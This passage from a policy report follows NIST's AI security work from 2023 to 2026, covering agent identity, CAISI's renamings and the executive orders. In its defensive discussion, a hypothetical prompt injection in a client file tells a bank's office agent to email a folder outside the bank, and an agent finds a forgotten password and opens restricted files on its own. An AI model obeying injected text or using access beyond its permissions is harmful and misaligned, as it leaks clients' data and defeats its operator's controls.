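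Booth and colleagues write that their questions "complement but are distinct from" those in CAISI's request. The main difference is how each center will use the answers. The NCCoE will use them to choose and scope a demonstration, and CAISI for guidelines and broader research.

To see whether the distinction holds for prompt injection, suppose one of the client's files contains hidden instructions for the office agent to email the whole folder to an outside address. The attack fails even if the model follows them, because the token described above doesn't give the agent permission to send email.

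Suppose the employee also wants the agent to email the briefing to her colleagues, so the token allows it to send messages. If the bank has not restricted the recipients, the agent can leak the folder with a valid identity and valid permissions. The bank can see from the log which agent did it and for whom, but only afterwards. Without that restriction, the bank depends on the model to ignore the hidden text, and CAISI's hijacking tests measure how reliably models do that.

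Booth and colleagues ask which controls can limit the damage after an injection. That is largely a matter of access control and fits the NCCoE's project well. They also ask which controls can prevent injection, but there the distinction between the NCCoE's work and CAISI's is weak, because the answers would be at least as useful to CAISI.

Prompt injection is also missing from the five areas of interest. The closest area is data flows, where the bank could withdraw the agent's permission to send email as soon as the agent opens an outside file. This would be a good control for the NCCoE to demonstrate, because it limits the damage without relying on the model to resist the injection. The overlap between the centers does little harm if they share what they learn.

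### The responses and the state of the project

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. That is several times as many as the draft Cyber AI Profile drew, though NIST may have counted the two differently. Some respondents have a commercial interest in the result. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), for example, cites the company's experience designing identity systems that organizations can adapt for agents.

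A respondent who signs as astral100 (2026) considers the project's focus on enterprises well-founded but its scope too narrow. The respondent wants it to include decentralized identifiers, which would let agents identify themselves on open networks.

In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo explain why agents that act for consumers are a harder case, though they do not address this proposal. A company has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password, it may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Standards bodies are at an early stage of work on this. It is reasonable to begin with agents that one organization controls, but many companies will soon have to deal with other people's agents too, and the first practice guide would not help them much with that.

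Another criticism is that giving an agent an identity does not make it safe. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent should need a certificate of safe behavior before it may act in sensitive contexts, and proposes this as a fourth use case. This requirement would in effect join the work of the two centers. However, CAISI's published tests would be a poor basis for the certificate because they mostly evaluate models rather than the complete agents that organizations deploy.

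Several readers made a similar point in comments below NIST's post. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can access but do not determine how it uses that access. Another noted that an agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent after being authorized, so that every step is valid but the result is no longer what the user approved.

Fisher and Galluzzo accept part of this, warning that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials. They point to emerging specifications for narrowing permissions each time work passes between agents. They also caution against asking a person to approve everything, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

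The NCCoE has since posted a summary of the comments to an online resource hub. In late 2026, the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", and the center now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The listing for Galluzzo's November talk still described the demonstration as "planned".

Booth and colleagues name a practice guide as the final product, but they say the comments will help decide whether a demonstration is the right approach. The NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description, the first step in a demonstration, so a practice guide is probably at least a year away. Meanwhile, NIST plans to release blog posts and other publications on agent identity, starting with a post on the principles of durable agent design.

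## How presidential orders changed NIST's AI work from 2023 to 2026

Three executive orders and one policy plan explain most of the changes in NIST's AI work since 2023. They affected CAISI most. The Commerce Department founded the center to help carry out the first order, and has since renamed it twice and changed its mission. The security guidance changed much less, and NIST still uses documents it wrote under an order President Trump has revoked.

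### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. NIST's assignments were in sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, according to *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) from IAPS, a nonprofit policy institute. The assignments covered guidelines for safe and secure AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, and international standards. NIST had 270 days to produce the main guidelines and published them on the last day, July 26, 2024, along with the full release of Dioptra.

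The order did not mention an AI safety institute. Commerce announced one within days, as a new body inside NIST that would test advanced models and write guidelines for their developers. ITL handled the tasks that built on its existing frameworks. Three of the resulting documents matter most for security:

| Document | Purpose | Office | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Applies the AI RMF to generative AI | ITL | Final since July 2024 |
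| SP 800-218A | Applies NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to AI models | ITL | Final since July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Helps developers to prevent misuse of powerful models | AI Safety Institute | Still a draft |

AI 600-1 describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for each. Information security is one of the 12. Others include false statements presented with confidence, help with making weapons, and harm to the environment.

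SP 800-218A is more practical for a security team. It builds on a framework of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. NIST extends those practices to protect training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and recommends checking data for signs of poisoning before using them. The bank with the bribed labeling contractor would find this advice more useful than either of the controls that the overlay outline matches to its attack.

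Draft AI 800-1 covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. It advises developers to estimate what the model could help an attacker do, protect it from theft, test it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. NIST's AI Safety Institute published a second draft in January 2025, days before the change of president, and NIST has not issued a final version.

The institute also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and that other leading developers had not signed. In late 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart nevertheless published joint test results for one model from each company.

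### Rescission and the first renaming

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In another order that month (text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), he told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to help write an action plan. Revoking the order did not cancel NIST's documents, because they are voluntary guidance that NIST can issue without a presidential order.

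Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on June 3, 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

The old institute had focused on understanding the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for dangerous capabilities, but Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the center several tasks with a more national purpose:

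- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, and the state of international competition
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

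The evidence partly supports both descriptions. A company could still go to the same center to have its model tested for whether it could help with cyberattacks, but the center's priorities had changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the US economy, international conditions that favor US AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of US AI from adversaries. The last two are close to NIST's other security work, but none of the five is about harm to the public more generally.

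### The AI Action Plan

The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan is a statement of policy rather than an executive order, but it includes specific assignments for agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a call to remove regulations that hold back US AI. NIST nevertheless got more work from it, including these tasks:

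| Task | Office | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF | NIST | Revision under way |
| Evaluate Chinese models and publish the results | CAISI | Reports on several models, beginning with DeepSeek's |
| Develop the science of AI evaluation | NIST, with other agencies | Reports on statistical methods and on monitoring after deployment |
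| Bring AI into standards and plans for incident response | NIST, including CAISI | Workshop, report and joint guidance |

None of these tasks names the NCCoE.

The work on incident response is the clearest example of a White House instruction becoming NIST guidance. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the plan's instruction in *AI Incident Management* at the opening of a workshop on May 14, 2026. Raunak works for ITL and Cihon for CAISI, and NIST said the discussion would inform both offices' work on the plan.

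More than 400 people took part in the workshop. The resulting report, NIST IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, among the areas for future work. Like the Cyber AI Profile, this update would add AI to guidance that security teams already use.

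In October 2026, NIST's CAISI also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting down an agent and notifying the government, with references to CSF 2.0 throughout.

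The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. If the bank's office agent leaked a folder because of hidden text in a client's file, that would not be a control incident, since an attacker wrote the instructions. It would be one if the agent found a forgotten password and used it to open restricted files on its own initiative. A bank that uses agents needs to prepare for both, so it would also need the ordinary guidance on cyberattacks.

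### The revision of the AI RMF

The instruction to revise the AI RMF is narrow, since most of the framework is unrelated to the three subjects. It most clearly affects a category under Govern on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. A subcategory under Measure covers the assessment of a system's environmental impact, which is broader than climate change, so NIST may have some choice about whether to keep that subcategory. The instruction does not mention the framework's general treatment of harmful bias.

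AI 600-1 could need larger changes if NIST applies the same rule to it, because its 12 risks include environmental impacts and information integrity, which covers misinformation. However, the plan mentions only the AI RMF itself.

More than 16 months after the plan, NIST had not replaced version 1.0 of the AI RMF. The NCCoE is waiting for the revision before it links the Cyber AI Profile to the AI RMF, even though the three subjects have little to do with cybersecurity.

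### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that gave national security agencies the leading role in testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It required them to consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce acting through the director of NIST.

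The process has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others, but not NIST.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using this section to require a license or approval for new models.

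This is a smaller role than NIST had in 2023, when it was responsible for writing the main testing guidelines. The change is less abrupt for CAISI, whose 2025 mission was to lead *unclassified* evaluations. NSA is also a reasonable choice for tests that may draw on secret knowledge of cyberattacks. But organizations outside government cannot read a classified benchmark or use it to compare products, so the new process does not replace CAISI's public reports.

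The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to AI security. It warns that voluntary testing will leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also says the order is unclear about which organizations should do technical work such as benchmarking and what resources they will have.

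For a small bank, the order's more immediate effect could be on defense, through two tasks that NIST does not lead. CISA has to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, to get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs.

### The change from "AI" to "SI"

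On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier publications keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

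The new term, "superintelligence" (SI), covers the same technology as "AI". The order borrows the definition of AI from the 2020 law that also called for the AI RMF, so a simple model that predicts equipment failures counts as SI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system that exceeds human abilities, so readers could easily misunderstand a NIST title. President Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

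NIST changed the names of current projects and left finished documents alone:

- CAISI became CAISSI, and its web page now has "SI" where the 2025 mission had "AI". The six tasks are otherwise almost the same. NIST has also replaced both references to ITL with "NIST staff", though this seems to be a change of wording rather than the end of their joint work.
- COSAiS became COSIS on October 20, and NIST noted that it had not altered previous documents. The January outline therefore keeps its old title on a page with the new one.
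- The NCCoE's page for the Cyber AI Profile became the *Cyber SI Profile*, while the draft keeps the name it had in December 2025.
- CAISI's newest draft guideline has the number SP 2400-801. Its earlier ones had numbers such as AI 800-1, so NIST may be dropping "AI" from document numbers as well.

The practical problem is mostly confusion. Someone looking for NIST's guidance now has to search for both terms. In the overlays, "SI" already stood for System and Information Integrity, a family of controls in SP 800-53, and those controls' codes still begin with "SI". Wiley also expects difficulties if federal documents use different terms from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs.

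*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that other agencies apply the order unevenly and that some of their pages use both terms. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". A company that works with the federal and California governments will probably have to use both terms for some time.

### CAISI's leadership, funding and independence

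The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. These details come from an Associated Press report of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which also mentions other departures.

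The administration has also brought the center closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

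Critics fear that the White House or the AI industry could influence what the center finds or publishes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued in the same report that policy should be left to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters of the move think it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

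The critics' concern is easier to support so far. In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Congress began to ask about the missing reports in August. There is no comparable sign yet of the extra funding. However, the press reports describe a risk that officials will change CAISI's findings but give no case in which they did.

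CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after the reported halt, and the incident practices followed in October, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". On November 24, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

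Separate public reporting on leading US models seems to have stopped. This would fit the AI Action Plan, which specifically calls for CAISI to publish on Chinese models. The lack of separate US reports leaves a gap for the bank, which is more likely to be choosing between US models for its office agent. The joint report on Kimi K3 included average scores for the most capable US models, but only for their skill at cyberattacks.

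CAISI's legal position is also weak. The Commerce Department set up and renamed the center on its own authority, so a future secretary could change it again the same way. Members of the House have proposed establishing the center in law. That would make it harder to abolish, but would protect its independence only if the law also specified who appoints the director and who decides what to publish.

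### What continued

The overlays show that the change of president had little effect on NIST's technical work. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, it still planned to draw on SP 800-218A, draft AI 800-1 and NIST AI 100-2, as well as SP 800-53. It had written SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1 in response to the order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The draft Cyber AI Profile likewise cites an action from AI 600-1.

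This is probably because their advice is useful under either policy. A developer has to protect model weights from theft whether the government's priority is public safety or competition with China. The overlays' continued reliance on draft AI 800-1 is less satisfactory, because an agency or company that follows them may have to consult a text that NIST last revised in January 2025 and might never finish.

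The NCCoE continued its AI projects through these changes. Under a separate cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, it formed a consortium with companies on secure software development. The consortium's project uses the general framework on which NIST based SP 800-218A.

The reports of departures, a small budget and White House supervision are about CAISI. They are not evidence of cuts at the NCCoE, which is a separate part of NIST. However, if CAISI publishes less about how agents fail, the NCCoE will have less public evidence to use in designing controls for them.
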